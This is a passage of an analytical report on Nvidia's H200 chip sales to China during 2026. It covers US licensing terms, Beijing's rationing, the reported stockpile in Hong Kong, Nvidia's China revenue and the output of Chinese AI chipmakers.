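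According to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*, engineers on the mainland can use chips in Hong Kong over network links. The city also has experience with chip shipments, as it handles more than half of China's chip imports, worth about $124 billion between January and May 2026. The restriction to public data would make this arrangement easier, because Chinese law limits the transfer of personal data out of the mainland.

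Running the chips there is much harder than storing them. Engadget notes that ByteDance and Tencent have no data centres in Hong Kong, and the city as a whole has only about 581 megawatts of data-centre capacity, according to figures that TechRepublic takes from Tom's Hardware. An H200 draws up to 700 watts. If a company with a US allowance of 75,000 chips brought 10,000 into the mainland and ran the other 65,000 in Hong Kong, the chips alone would need:

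65,000 × 700 W = 45.5 megawatts

This is about 8% of Hong Kong's total capacity. Ten such companies would need 455 megawatts, or 78% of it, not counting cooling, networking and the rest of each server. Existing customers already occupy much of the space.

A 10-hectare site for data centres is under construction at Sandy Ridge, near the border, but new data centres would not fully solve the problem because Hong Kong is also short of electricity. The city has had an electricity deficit since 1994, with recent shortfalls of more than 1,500 kilowatt-hours per resident each year, according to an opinion article in the South China Morning Post. Hong Kong covers the gap with imports, some of them from the Daya Bay nuclear power station on the mainland. One H200 running at full power for a year uses about 6,100 kilowatt-hours, as much as the shortfall for four residents.

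A person familiar with the situation told the Financial Times it was "a dilemma", because everyone needed the chips but struggled to use them in Hong Kong. The person hoped Beijing would gradually relax its controls.

### Where the Chinese and American terms conflict

Beijing's preference for Hong Kong complicates US licensing. Nvidia's application has to describe physical security at the site where the chips will be, so a buyer that had named a data centre in Shenzhen would presumably need BIS's agreement to run them in Hong Kong instead. If the buyer rented space there from another company, BIS might also want to know who that company was and who else could access the machines.

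A buyer that moved to Hong Kong would still need the licence. The Next Web argues that relocating stopped being a loophole on 31 May, when BIS clarified that Chinese-headquartered companies need licences wherever they operate. Moving to Hong Kong may never have been a loophole, because US export rules have treated the city as part of China since December 2020.

Requiring H200 buyers to also buy a quota of Chinese chips could expose them to US penalties. In May 2025, BIS warned that companies using certain Huawei Ascend chips risked breaking US export rules, because Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology without a licence. A company that bought those chips to meet Beijing's condition would also be relying on a US licence for its H200s, so it would have more to lose than a company that bought only from Huawei.

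Beijing is most uneasy about the American condition that sends the chips through the United States. Chinese officials worry that someone could tamper with them on the way, according to a Reuters report carried by Aaj TV. Under the January rule, buyers have no practical way to avoid this route.

The two governments seem to agree that China's armed forces should not use the H200, though Beijing presumably objects because it does not trust the chip.

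### Why an approved company might not order

In January, approved companies had a reason to wait because the terms were unsettled. By August the terms were clearer, but a company still had little reason to order its full US allowance. A company that could buy 75,000 chips but bring only 10,000 into the mainland might order only the 10,000. The other 65,000 would cost about $1.76 billion at $27,000 each and might sit in a Hong Kong warehouse, losing value as newer chips came out. A company that expected Beijing to relent might buy them anyway, to be sure of having them once Beijing let them in.

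Demand for Nvidia chips in China was strong despite the lack of H200 orders. By the end of October, mainland sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, one person told Reuters (AsiaOne). Reuters also reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500s, a less powerful Nvidia chip that complies with US export limits. Those orders were worth over $35 billion at list price, more than three times what the 400,000 H200s approved in January would have cost.

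## How many chips reached China, from February to November 2026

By early November 2026, reported deliveries of H200s to mainland China totaled a few tens of thousands. Nvidia's revenue suggests that it had sold more, perhaps 60,000 to 90,000, to Chinese customers. Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, far more than Nvidia's China revenue can account for.

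In the table, shipments include chips that got no further than Hong Kong, while deliveries include only chips that reached the mainland. A dash means no figure is publicly known.

| Date in 2026 | Orders | Shipments | Deliveries to the mainland | Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | No firm orders known | None | None | None |
| March | Nvidia said it had some | None known | None known | None |
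| Mid-May | Some buyers pulled back | None | None | None |
| Mid-July | – | Very few | – | – |
| 18 August | Distributors were taking orders again | Small batches | About 10,000 each to ByteDance and Tencent | – |
| 6 November | – | About 600,000 in Hong Kong | About 10,000 each to several companies | $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October |
| 17 November | – | Stopped | – | None in Nvidia's forecast |

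### Orders without deliveries, February to July

The first official count was zero. David Peters of the Commerce Department gave Congress that figure on 24 February, Bloomberg Government reported. Nvidia received its first licence that month, so it could already have had a licence but made no sales.

In March, Nvidia said it had received orders from Chinese customers, and one source told Reuters that the Chinese authorities had approved sales. Nvidia also restarted H200 production, two months after makers of the chip's parts reportedly stopped work because of the Chinese block.

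The restart is better evidence of real demand than December's order figures, because Nvidia had to commit money and factory time to it. But Nvidia was not relying on Chinese sales alone, since it could sell any surplus H200s elsewhere. The restart also had little effect on when the first chips could arrive. Advanced chips take months to make and package, so those started in March would probably not have been ready before the summer.

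A shortage of chips does not explain why no H200s had reached China by the spring, unless Nvidia had sold much of its December stock elsewhere.

No H200s had arrived by mid-May either, according to Reuters' sources and US licensing records. Nvidia's revenue for the quarter that ended on 26 April was $81.6 billion, none of it from H200 sales to China.

By mid-July Nvidia had shipped very few H200s to China, as Li reported that month.

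### The first deliveries

The first reported deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent. On 18 August, the Financial Times, citing two people, reported that small batches had entered the mainland and that each company had received about 10,000 chips. Many other outlets carried the news, but they largely summarised the Financial Times report, so they add little independent confirmation.

Together the two companies had received about 5% of the 400,000 chips that Beijing had reportedly approved in January for them and Alibaba. The deliveries were also small for Nvidia:

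20,000 × $27,000 = $540 million

Nvidia (2026) reported data-centre revenue of $89.0 billion for the quarter that ended on 26 July. Even if the company had counted the revenue from all 20,000 chips in that quarter, it would have made up 0.6% of the total.

Nvidia published those results on 26 August, eight days after the Financial Times report. It forecast revenue of $108 billion for the next quarter, assuming no sales of data-centre computing products in China. Some chips had already reached Chinese customers by then, so Nvidia was probably being cautious about whether Beijing would let in more.

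Three people told Reuters in early November that Beijing had let in some more chips. Only one of them gave a figure, about 10,000 chips each for several major internet companies, according to AsiaOne. Those companies presumably included ByteDance and Tencent. If "several" means three to five, the total was 30,000 to 50,000 chips, but this depends on one person's rough figure.

The small quantities that reportedly came through intermediaries would add to this, but Reuters' sources did not say how many chips. Some may have been licensed chips sold through approved distributors such as Lenovo. Smuggled chips would not appear in licensing records or Nvidia's count of licensed sales.

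### The earnings call of 17 November

Nvidia gave its first substantial figure for these sales on 17 November, in an investor call about the quarter ending 25 October. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, was also interim chief executive following Jensen Huang's resignation, which Nvidia had announced on 12 November (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*).

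Kress said Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper data-centre products to China during the quarter. She then said "we are no longer shipping" such products there, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. A Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), also gives the $2.4 billion figure.

This is the most reliable figure on H200 sales. A named executive gave it to investors, whom a listed company is not allowed to mislead, while the delivery figures come from anonymous sources. But the executive's figure is an amount of money and does not show how many chips Nvidia sold or where they went.

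The sales were a small part of Nvidia's business. For the same quarter, Nvidia (2026) reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion, so China's share was:

$2.4 billion ÷ $107.6 billion ≈ 2.2%

They were also a small part of what Nvidia had hoped to sell in China. The two million chips that Chinese companies reportedly ordered in December would have brought in $54 billion, more than 22 times as much.

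Nvidia had left China out of its August forecast, so the forecast did not include the $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper products there. Total revenue was $115.8 billion, $7.8 billion above the middle of the forecast, and the China sales account for about 31% of the difference. Without them, revenue would have been $113.4 billion, still above the top of the forecast range.

The US government also earned something from these sales. The 25% tariff on $2.4 billion of chips would come to $600 million at most.

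### How many chips $2.4 billion would buy

At the reported price of about $27,000, Nvidia's revenue for the quarter would represent:

$2,400,000,000 ÷ $27,000 ≈ 89,000 chips

The figure of 89,000 chips is well above the 30,000 to 50,000 that several internet companies may have received on the mainland. Nvidia would have needed about nine buyers taking 10,000 chips each to reach it. This is just possible, since Washington had cleared around ten Chinese companies, but a source who knew of nine deliveries would probably not have said "several".

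The price could explain part of the gap. The $27,000 figure comes from reports in December and January, before customers knew all the terms. Nvidia may have passed some or all of the tariff on to customers, and it may also have sold some H200s mounted on boards with other equipment, which would raise the revenue per chip.

| Average revenue per H200 | Chips in $2.4 billion |
|---|---|
| $27,000 (the reported price) | 89,000 |
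| $33,750 (the reported price plus the whole tariff) | 71,000 |
| $40,000 (HotHardware's highest estimate) | 60,000 |
| $48,000 | 50,000 |
| $80,000 | 30,000 |

A higher price alone would explain the gap only if Nvidia had earned at least $48,000 per chip, nearly 80% more than the reported price. Mainland resellers were asking even more than that for H200s in servers, but that money went to the resellers.

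The number of H200s sold is also uncertain because Kress spoke of licensed Hopper products, a category that includes the H20 as well as the H200. Headlines such as Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) refer instead to the H200, saying that Nvidia has stopped selling it to China. If H20s made up some of the $2.4 billion, Nvidia sold fewer H200s than the table suggests but more chips in total, because an H20 costs less than half as much. Large H20 sales are unlikely because Beijing had discouraged companies from buying that chip since 2025.

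Nvidia's quarter began on 27 July, three weeks before the Financial Times reported the first deliveries. If some of those chips had been delivered before 27 July, their revenue would belong to the previous quarter, and the $2.4 billion would have to come from even more chips that nobody had reported.

### Whether sales to Hong Kong explain the gap

The most likely explanation is that Nvidia sold some H200s to Chinese customers who kept them in Hong Kong, where Beijing reportedly wanted most of the chips to stay. Under US accounting rules, a company records a sale when the customer takes control of the goods, so Nvidia could count the revenue from chips handed over to a customer at a Hong Kong warehouse even if Chinese customs never let them onto the mainland.

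Nvidia would have good reason to count such sales in its China figure, because a chip for ByteDance needs the same kind of US licence whether it goes to Hong Kong or Beijing.

If 30,000 to 50,000 of the 89,000 chips went to the mainland, 39,000 to 59,000 stayed outside it. Hong Kong could easily have held that many, because they would be at most a tenth of the reported stockpile there.

Distributors such as Lenovo, which resumed taking orders in mid-August, could also account for some of the difference. If a distributor bought chips from Nvidia to build into servers, Nvidia could record the sale before the distributor had delivered anything. The chips could then sit in a factory or warehouse until the NDRC approved the customer's order.

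These explanations could all be true at once, and each would make the mainland total lower than Nvidia's sales. The $2.4 billion is therefore a poor measure of how much computing power Chinese companies gained on the mainland. But at the reported price, it implies that Nvidia sold at most about 89,000 licensed H200s to China in the quarter.

### The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong

Reuters reported on 6 November, citing two people familiar with the matter, that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. Nvidia, the NDRC, MIIT and the Hong Kong government did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment (AsiaOne). This stockpile is much harder to reconcile with Nvidia's revenue.

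If Nvidia had sold all of these chips at the reported price, it would have earned:

600,000 × $27,000 = $16.2 billion

Six hundred thousand chips is nearly seven times the 89,000 that Nvidia reported selling in the quarter. Even if all 89,000 were still in Hong Kong, the other 511,000 would be unexplained.

Sales in other quarters probably do not explain the 511,000 chips. Nvidia earned nothing from the H200 in China before late April. Selling that many in the following quarter would have brought in $13.8 billion, or about 16% of its data-centre revenue, but shipments were reportedly minimal at the time. Nvidia is also unlikely to have sold that many between 25 October and 6 November, because its forecast for the quarter that includes those days contains no licensed Hopper products.

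Most of the stockpile therefore seems to be chips that Nvidia had not yet counted as sold to China. The simplest possibility is that Nvidia still owned them and had moved them close to its customers, hoping Beijing would let them in. The number is about the same as Nvidia's reported December stock of ordinary H200s, so Nvidia may have sent much of that stock to Hong Kong, though no report says so.

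Nvidia's balance sheet has room for this. The company keeps about 75% of its revenue after the cost of making its products, so an H200 that sells for $27,000 might cost it around $6,750, assuming that the H200 is as profitable as its other chips. The tariff could add up to another $6,750:

600,000 × ($6,750 + $6,750) = $8.1 billion

Nvidia's inventories rose from $21.4 billion in January to $31.6 billion in late July, probably largely because it was preparing to sell its new Vera Rubin chips. The inventories could have included several billion dollars' worth of H200s, but the published total does not show whether they did.

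Half of that $8.1 billion would be tariff, which is a reason to doubt that Nvidia sent all of the chips through the United States on its own account. It would have paid the US government about $4 billion, more than the $2.4 billion it earned from Chinese customers that quarter, for chips that Beijing might never admit.

Nvidia also does not appear to have written off a large stock of chips. When Washington restricted the H20 in 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, and its gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) fell to about 61% that quarter. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, its gross margin was 74.8%, down only 0.2 percentage points from the previous quarter (Nvidia). A $4 billion charge would have lowered it by about 3.5 points.

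This does not rule out Nvidia as the owner, because the H200 has a market outside China, whereas the H20 was made only for China. Nvidia could have kept the chips on its books at full cost if it expected to sell them to someone else. It may also have expected Beijing to relent right up to the end of the quarter.

Customers could have paid for some of the chips without receiving them. Nvidia would record such payments as a liability until it delivered, and full payment by Chinese customers for 600,000 chips would create a liability of $16.2 billion. The line of Nvidia's balance sheet that would normally include most such payments rose by only $5.6 billion between January and late July, to $27.0 billion for the whole company. Chinese customers had therefore probably not paid in full for that many chips by July. This supports Nvidia's denial in January that it demanded payment upfront, although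 customers may have paid after July or put down smaller deposits.

Some of the chips may also have bypassed the licensing system. A reseller could have bought H200s in another country and taken them to Hong Kong, and Nvidia would then have recorded the revenue elsewhere. This would break US rules if the reseller had no licence. Several hundred thousand chips would be difficult to hide, but such resales could account for part of the stock.

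The licence totals suggest that most of these chips came through the official route. BIS had approved almost 580,000 Nvidia chips for China by May, close to the number in storage. Adding the 30,000 to 50,000 on the mainland gives 630,000 to 650,000, which exceeds the May total, so Nvidia would have needed some further licences. Alternatively, the two sources may have rounded up, or counted chips that customers had reserved as well as those physically in Hong Kong.

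The stockpile figure is less reliable than the revenue figure because it comes from two people, nobody has confirmed it, and it fits the accounts only if most of the chips had not yet been sold. Even if the true number were half as large, Hong Kong would still have held several times as many H200s as the mainland had received.

Few of the 600,000 chips can have been in use there, since together they would draw about 72% of Hong Kong's data-centre capacity.

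### Why Nvidia stopped shipping

Kress said there were no current plans for further shipments and that Nvidia's forecast included no licensed Hopper products. She did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent, according to AsiaOne.

Nvidia's statement that it was no longer shipping is much stronger evidence of a halt than its forecast, because it describes what the company was already doing. The forecast alone would be weak evidence, since Nvidia had excluded China from its August forecast too and then sold $2.4 billion worth of chips there.

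Some reports made the halt sound broader than it was. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that the forecast excludes Chinese data-centre revenue, but the sentence Reuters quoted covers only licensed Hopper products. Kress's statement does not rule out deliveries of the RTX Pro 5500s that Chinese companies had ordered, because those are not Hopper chips.

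Nvidia may have stopped because of the stockpile itself. If 600,000 H200s were already in Hong Kong and Beijing was admitting them about 10,000 at a time, Nvidia would gain nothing by sending more, because it would have to pay the tariff on each new chip and the chips would lose value while they waited. On this view, Beijing caused the stop by delaying the chips, even if it had given Nvidia no new instruction.

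Nvidia may also have run out of licences. If most of the stockpile came through the official route, the company would have used up roughly the whole amount that BIS had approved by May. It would then have needed further licences to ship more, and the public records do not cover that period.

A change in US policy is a third possibility. BIS issued its rule on overseas data centres on 16 November, the day before the call. But that rule covers chips outside China and does not obviously prevent licensed sales to Chinese companies at home, and it is unclear whether Nvidia stopped before or after the rule came out.

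Harvey Jones, Nvidia's new board chair, came closest to giving an explanation. Deccan Chronicle reported him as saying the board recognised that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". He may have meant Washington, Beijing or both.

Nvidia had little financial reason to keep trying to sell an older chip in China, which provided 2% of its data-centre revenue, when customers elsewhere were buying its newest chips so quickly. On the same call, it raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028 from 70% to about 75%, and Kerravala reports that sales of Vera Rubin had grown faster than those of any earlier Nvidia product.

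After the halt, what happens to the chips in Hong Kong depends partly on who owns them. If Chinese companies or distributors already own them, Beijing could still let them in without any further shipment from Nvidia. If Nvidia owns them, it would have to resume sales to China or find other buyers. No resumption of sales was publicly known by early December 2026.

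## Protecting Chinese chipmakers during a computing shortage as an explanation

Most analysts see Beijing's treatment of the H200 as a compromise. The government wants Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese chip designers to have reliable customers, but China's AI companies are short of computing power, so officials ration Nvidia's chips instead of banning them. Reuters explained the January approvals this way in a report carried by TRT World. In July, Feng quoted analysts who called the new plan a "middle-ground solution" that would help companies train advanced models while domestic chipmakers improved their products.

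Chinese officials have not publicly said that they restricted H200 imports to protect domestic chipmakers, so the plausibility of this explanation depends on how well it fits their decisions and the state of China's chip industry.

### How guaranteed customers help a chipmaker

A chip factory cuts many processors from each silicon wafer, and at first a large share are defective. As the factory makes more, its engineers find the causes, and each working chip gets cheaper to make. Sales also fund the next design and the next factory. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research firm Rhodium Group, argues that China's protected home market gives its companies enough demand to improve production and fund new designs and factories, and that no single Western market could match it.

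Chipmaking equipment provides a rough precedent. Over the seven quarters after the second quarter of 2024, the five largest Chinese toolmakers grew by an average of 36% a year, while the five leading foreign firms' sales in China shrank by 3% a year. Goujon and colleagues link this to China's push for self-sufficiency. US export controls probably also held the foreign firms back, so the figures do not isolate the effect of protected demand.

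Customers also improve a chip's software. According to Epoch AI, leading AI developers push Nvidia's chips to their limits and expose problems, which Nvidia then fixes in its software or its next chip design. Chinese developers could help Huawei in the same way. A team that spends months getting a model to run well on CANN, Huawei's software platform, makes the work easier for the next customer. But Epoch AI finds that Chinese developers still choose Nvidia's chips when they can get them, so unlimited H200 imports would take away many of the users Huawei needs most.

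### How many AI chips China can make

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would together have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, a summary of the same research, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia until 2030.

China Money Network's *China’s Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026) gives a figure of 3.5 million chips for the whole industry in 2026. It does not say who made the estimate, so the figure deserves less weight. Goujon and colleagues estimate how many processors China could make for Huawei's chips in 2027.

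| Source | What it counts | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Huawei's AI chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | Under 4% of Nvidia's computing output, or 6% at most |
| Epoch AI | Huawei's chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory, 2026 | 240,000 | – |
| China Money Network | All Chinese AI chips, 2026 | 3.5 million, about a million of them made abroad | – |
| Goujon and colleagues | Processors for Huawei's AI chips, 2027 | – | 1.2 million to more than 6 million |

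These figures show why unlimited H200 imports would worry Chinese chipmakers. If other companies' chips are as powerful on average as Huawei's, the whole industry's output in 2026 would equal about two million H100s:

3,500,000 × (880,000 ÷ 1,500,000) ≈ 2,050,000

An H200 has the same processor as an H100, so the two million H200s that Chinese companies reportedly ordered in December would have provided about as much computing power as all the chips Chinese designers will produce this year. The 400,000 that Beijing approved in January would have provided about a fifth as much.

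Manufacturing is one limit on Chinese chip output. US export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, so SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, makes Huawei's processors with an older, less precise process. Goujon and colleagues estimate that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has more than 11 times as much capacity on newer processes as SMIC and Huawei have on this older one.

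The range for 2027 is wide because nobody outside SMIC knows what share of its processors will work. The high figure is based on half of them working and AI chips getting half of the capacity. The low figure is based on AI chips getting a quarter of the capacity, which accounts for a factor of two between the figures. The remaining difference implies that only about one processor in five would work.

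High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside the processor, is an even tighter limit. Chinese companies built up a stock of more than ten million foreign HBM stacks before the US restrictions of December 2024, but Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that 430,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year depend on the stock or on smuggled memory, and another 80,000 on smuggled memory alone. Half of the total, 750,000 chips, use slower memory. These chips have a third of the H200's memory bandwidth, and Huawei designed them for the first stage of inference, when a model reads the user's prompt.

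China's largest memory maker, CXMT, planned to mass-produce HBM in 2026, but in late November no Chinese company was making it in volume, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Huawei was shipping its own HBM without saying who had made it. Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may therefore be optimistic. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output in 2028 would still equal only about a million H100s if it had to rely on Chinese HBM alone.

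Guaranteed customers cannot quickly remove this limit, because Huawei cannot sell chips it lacks the memory to finish. Those customers can give CXMT a reason to build more factories, but the factories would mostly help in later years.

### How Chinese chips compare in training

McGuire puts the best American chips at about five times the power of Huawei's best, rising to 17 times by 2027. Those American chips are not for sale in China, so the H200 is the more useful comparison. It is about twice as fast as the Ascend 950DT, Huawei's best new chip of 2026. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT will cost about $20,000. With the H200 at its reported price of $27,000, the computing speed per dollar is:

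H200: 1,979 ÷ $27,000 ≈ 0.073 trillion operations per second

950DT: 1,000 ÷ $20,000 = 0.050 trillion operations per second

The H200 provides nearly 50% more computing power per dollar than the 950DT, and computing power matters most in training. For inference, where memory bandwidth matters more, the 950DT offers about 12% more bandwidth per dollar. Officials could therefore reserve inference for Chinese chips at a fairly low cost to AI companies, but requiring them to train on Chinese chips would be expensive.

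Software also makes training on Chinese chips harder. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for these chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs. Even Huawei's engineers could not rescue DeepSeek's failed training run on Huawei chips. Epoch AI thinks training on Chinese chips is possible but puts developers at a disadvantage. Goujon and colleagues report that Huawei's main system in 2025 also needed 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same computing, although China has plenty of power.

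Huawei is trying to close the gap sooner. At its annual conference in September 2026, it brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). Huawei could match the H200's speed in early 2027 instead of late 2027, but it would still have to find enough memory to make the chip in large numbers.

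### The evidence of a shortage

China Money Network estimates Chinese demand for AI chips in 2026 at more than five million, at least 1.5 million more than the domestic supply. Other reports also describe a shortage. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported in August that domestic chips still could not fully replace H200s, even though Huawei had sold all the 910Cs it could make. Huawei admitted at its September conference that supply could not keep up with demand. In *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026), a Maybank analyst said that by November SMIC was running at 98% of capacity and buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips.

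Prices on the unofficial market also suggest a shortage. In October, mainland sellers were asking 6 million yuan or more (roughly $890,000) for a server with eight H200s, about triple the price a year earlier. Eight H200s at Nvidia's reported price would cost $216,000, although a server also contains other expensive parts. The source who gave Reuters the server price said that sellers wanted more than 20 million yuan for servers with the banned Blackwell chips, AsiaOne reported.

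The H200 price is an asking price from a single source. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports a university's purchase of two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, documented in a procurement result of 21 October. That is about $65,000 per card, or 2.4 times Nvidia's reported price. At the university's price, eight cards would cost 3.5 million yuan, well below the server's price.

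High prices show that some buyers would pay far more for an H200 than Nvidia charges, but they do not prove that Chinese chipmakers are failing to meet demand. Beijing's own restrictions make H200s scarce, and rising memory prices worldwide raise the cost of any server.

#### Orders for the RTX Pro 5500

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of Nvidia's weaker RTX Pro 5500 cards, the clearest sign of demand for its chips. The cards cost about $11,400 each, and orders from all Chinese customers exceeded six million, according to sources cited in Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). The card is for powerful office computers, not the large clusters used to train AI models, but it is among the best Nvidia products that Chinese companies can buy under US rules. Nvidia blamed "outdated" restrictions, according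 to Stan's *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (2026).

Nvidia could not fill most of these orders. One of Reuters' sources said customers might get 5% to 10% of what they asked for, and another said Nvidia could make at most three million cards worldwide in 2027. Bloomberg's sources later expected about 1% of the order, or tens of thousands of cards, to arrive over the next few months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*. Companies that expect to receive only a tenth of their order have good reason to ask for more than they need, so six million probably overstates real demand.

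#### Computing abroad and smuggled chips

Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips in other countries. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates that overseas data centres supply about 30% of their AI computing power. Kok and colleagues report that the Institute for Progress projected this rented capacity would equal about a million H100s at the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later. The 2026 figure is more than all the computing power that Huawei will produce that year.

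Tencent agreed to lease 100,000 chips in Southeast Asian data centres from the US company Oracle, according to China Money Network, which says such data centres use chips like Nvidia's B300. If all 100,000 were B300s, they would provide about 23 times as much computing power as the 10,000 H200s that Tencent reportedly received on the mainland.

The new US rule on overseas data centres, which took effect on 19 November, threatens this supply. Tencent said its next generation of models could take longer to develop, and Alibaba said it might scale back its long-term plans for data centres. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance.

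Smuggling is also a sign of unmet demand, though its scale is much less certain. In *No Red Flags*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If each chip and its supporting equipment drew 1.5 kilowatts, that would be about a million chips. Part of their evidence is that China records importing far more servers from Taiwan than Taiwan records exporting to China. Smuggling doesn't explain all of that difference, because China records goods by where they were made, while Taiwan records them by where it first shipped them.

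### What the explanation predicts

A policy meant both to protect Chinese chipmakers and to ease the computing shortage could allow almost any number of imports, depending on how much weight officials give each aim. The total is therefore a weak test of this explanation, and a better one is which companies officials allow to buy the chips and for what uses.

If officials wanted to ease the shortage while hurting Chinese chipmakers as little as possible, they would give H200s to the companies training the most advanced models, which have the most trouble replacing Nvidia. They would reserve inference for domestic chips and ask buyers why they couldn't use a Chinese chip. Most of this matches the reported policy. ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek got the first approvals, and the July plan limited H200s to training and required companies to justify their purchases. Domestic purchase quotas,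 which officials discussed in January, would also fit.

The explanation is less consistent with the number of H200s that Beijing allowed. China Money Network's figures imply a shortage of at least 1.5 million chips. If the missing chips are as powerful on average as Huawei's, about 880,000 H200s would fill the gap. The following table compares that figure with what Beijing allowed.

| Beijing's decision | H200s | Share of the estimated gap |
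|---|---|---|
| January approval | 400,000 | 45% |
| July plan | Possibly fewer than 200,000 | Under 23% |
| Reported deliveries to the mainland by November | 30,000 to 50,000 | 3% to 6% |

The January figure looks like a deliberate compromise, since it would have eased the shortage without ending it. The chips actually delivered barely reduced the shortage. Rented computing may partly explain why deliveries fell short of the January figure, because officials had less reason to admit H200s while companies could use better Nvidia chips abroad. It is unclear whether China Money Network's demand figure includes work that companies already do in overseas data centres.

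Chinese chipmakers have also gained market share, as would be expected if Beijing were protecting them. In June, Deng (2026) reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* that both companies would expand at home as Nvidia retreated. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect domestic chips to take 90% of the market, while Wang estimates that Nvidia still had 55% in 2025. These gains are weak evidence of Beijing's motives, because US export controls would also have raised Chinese chipmakers' share.

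### Where the explanation fits badly

The shortage cannot explain why Beijing changed course in January, because neither the demand for computing nor Huawei's output can have changed much in the two weeks between the guidance against buying H200s and the first approvals. The explanation is more plausible if officials had planned to ration the chips all along and stopped orders while they settled the details. Reports that officials paused orders in early January to prevent stockpiling, and that they were preparing purchase rules, support this. But it does not explain why officials were ready to approve purchases in late January, before they had agreed on the conditions.

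It is also hard to see which sales Beijing was protecting in 2026, because a company that buys an H200 does not take a sale from Huawei when Huawei has sold every chip it can make. The stronger argument for protection is that H200s bought in 2026 could reduce Huawei's sales in later years. Those chips could still be running models in 2029, and a company that builds its data centres and software around Nvidia's chips would be harder for Huawei to win over. If China can make close to six million processors for Huawei's chips in 2027, and enough memory to go with them, Huawei will need those customers soon. Even so, officials could have admitted more H200s for training without leaving any Chinese chip unsold in 2026.

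The allowance also shrank as the shortage continued. Officials may have become more confident in domestic chips, as Huawei was bringing forward its next training chip and Alibaba had launched a new chip, the Zhenwu V900. But Shi Shenchang, a lawyer who advises on export controls, told the South China Morning Post in July that domestic chips were unlikely to fill the gap in the near term. If officials agreed, it is hard to explain why they left about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong.

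The RTX Pro 5500 orders are a bigger problem for this explanation. The card is better suited to running models than to training large ones, so it competes with Chinese chips in the part of the market Beijing most wants to reserve for them. A government that cared only about protecting its chipmakers would restrict this card before the H200. Beijing told companies in September 2025 to cancel their orders for a similar card, the RTX Pro 6000D, but China Money Network reported in October 2026 that large Chinese companies had been buying it.

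Officials may not have needed to act yet. China Money Network reports that Chinese regulators were questioning whether companies needed such cards. Customs could also still block cards that companies had ordered. Nvidia's limits kept the numbers down too. If it filled 5% to 10% of orders for six million cards, China would get 300,000 to 600,000 cards, worth $3.4 billion to $6.8 billion. That is less than the $10.8 billion that the 400,000 H200s approved in January would have cost, but still a large sum for Chinese chipmakers to lose.

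Renting chips abroad also weakens the protection of Chinese chipmakers. A developer that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia keeps writing software for Nvidia's platform and does nothing to improve Huawei's. Beijing may have tolerated this because the shortage was so severe. If so, the new US rule provides a test, because officials balancing protection against the shortage should let more H200s into the mainland as companies lose access to overseas data centres. On 25 November, six days after the rule took effect, Kok and colleagues still described access to Nvidia's chips inside China as uncertain.

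## Bargaining, security fears and divided agencies as explanations

Protecting Chinese chipmakers would give Beijing a reason to ration the H200, but it does not explain why officials blocked the chip in mid-January, approved imports of more than 400,000 two weeks later and then let very few in. Analysts and commentators have suggested three other explanations: Beijing was using the chip to bargain with Washington, it distrusted the chip or its American supply, or it had not yet settled on a policy.

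### The H200 as a bargaining card

When Chinese customs blocked the H200, Trump was planning to visit Beijing in April. Reva Goujon of Rhodium Group told Reuters that Beijing was testing what "bigger concessions" it could get on US-led technology controls. GDN Online reported that McGuire thought Beijing saw the United States as "desperate to sell AI chips" and that Beijing expected something in return for letting companies buy them.

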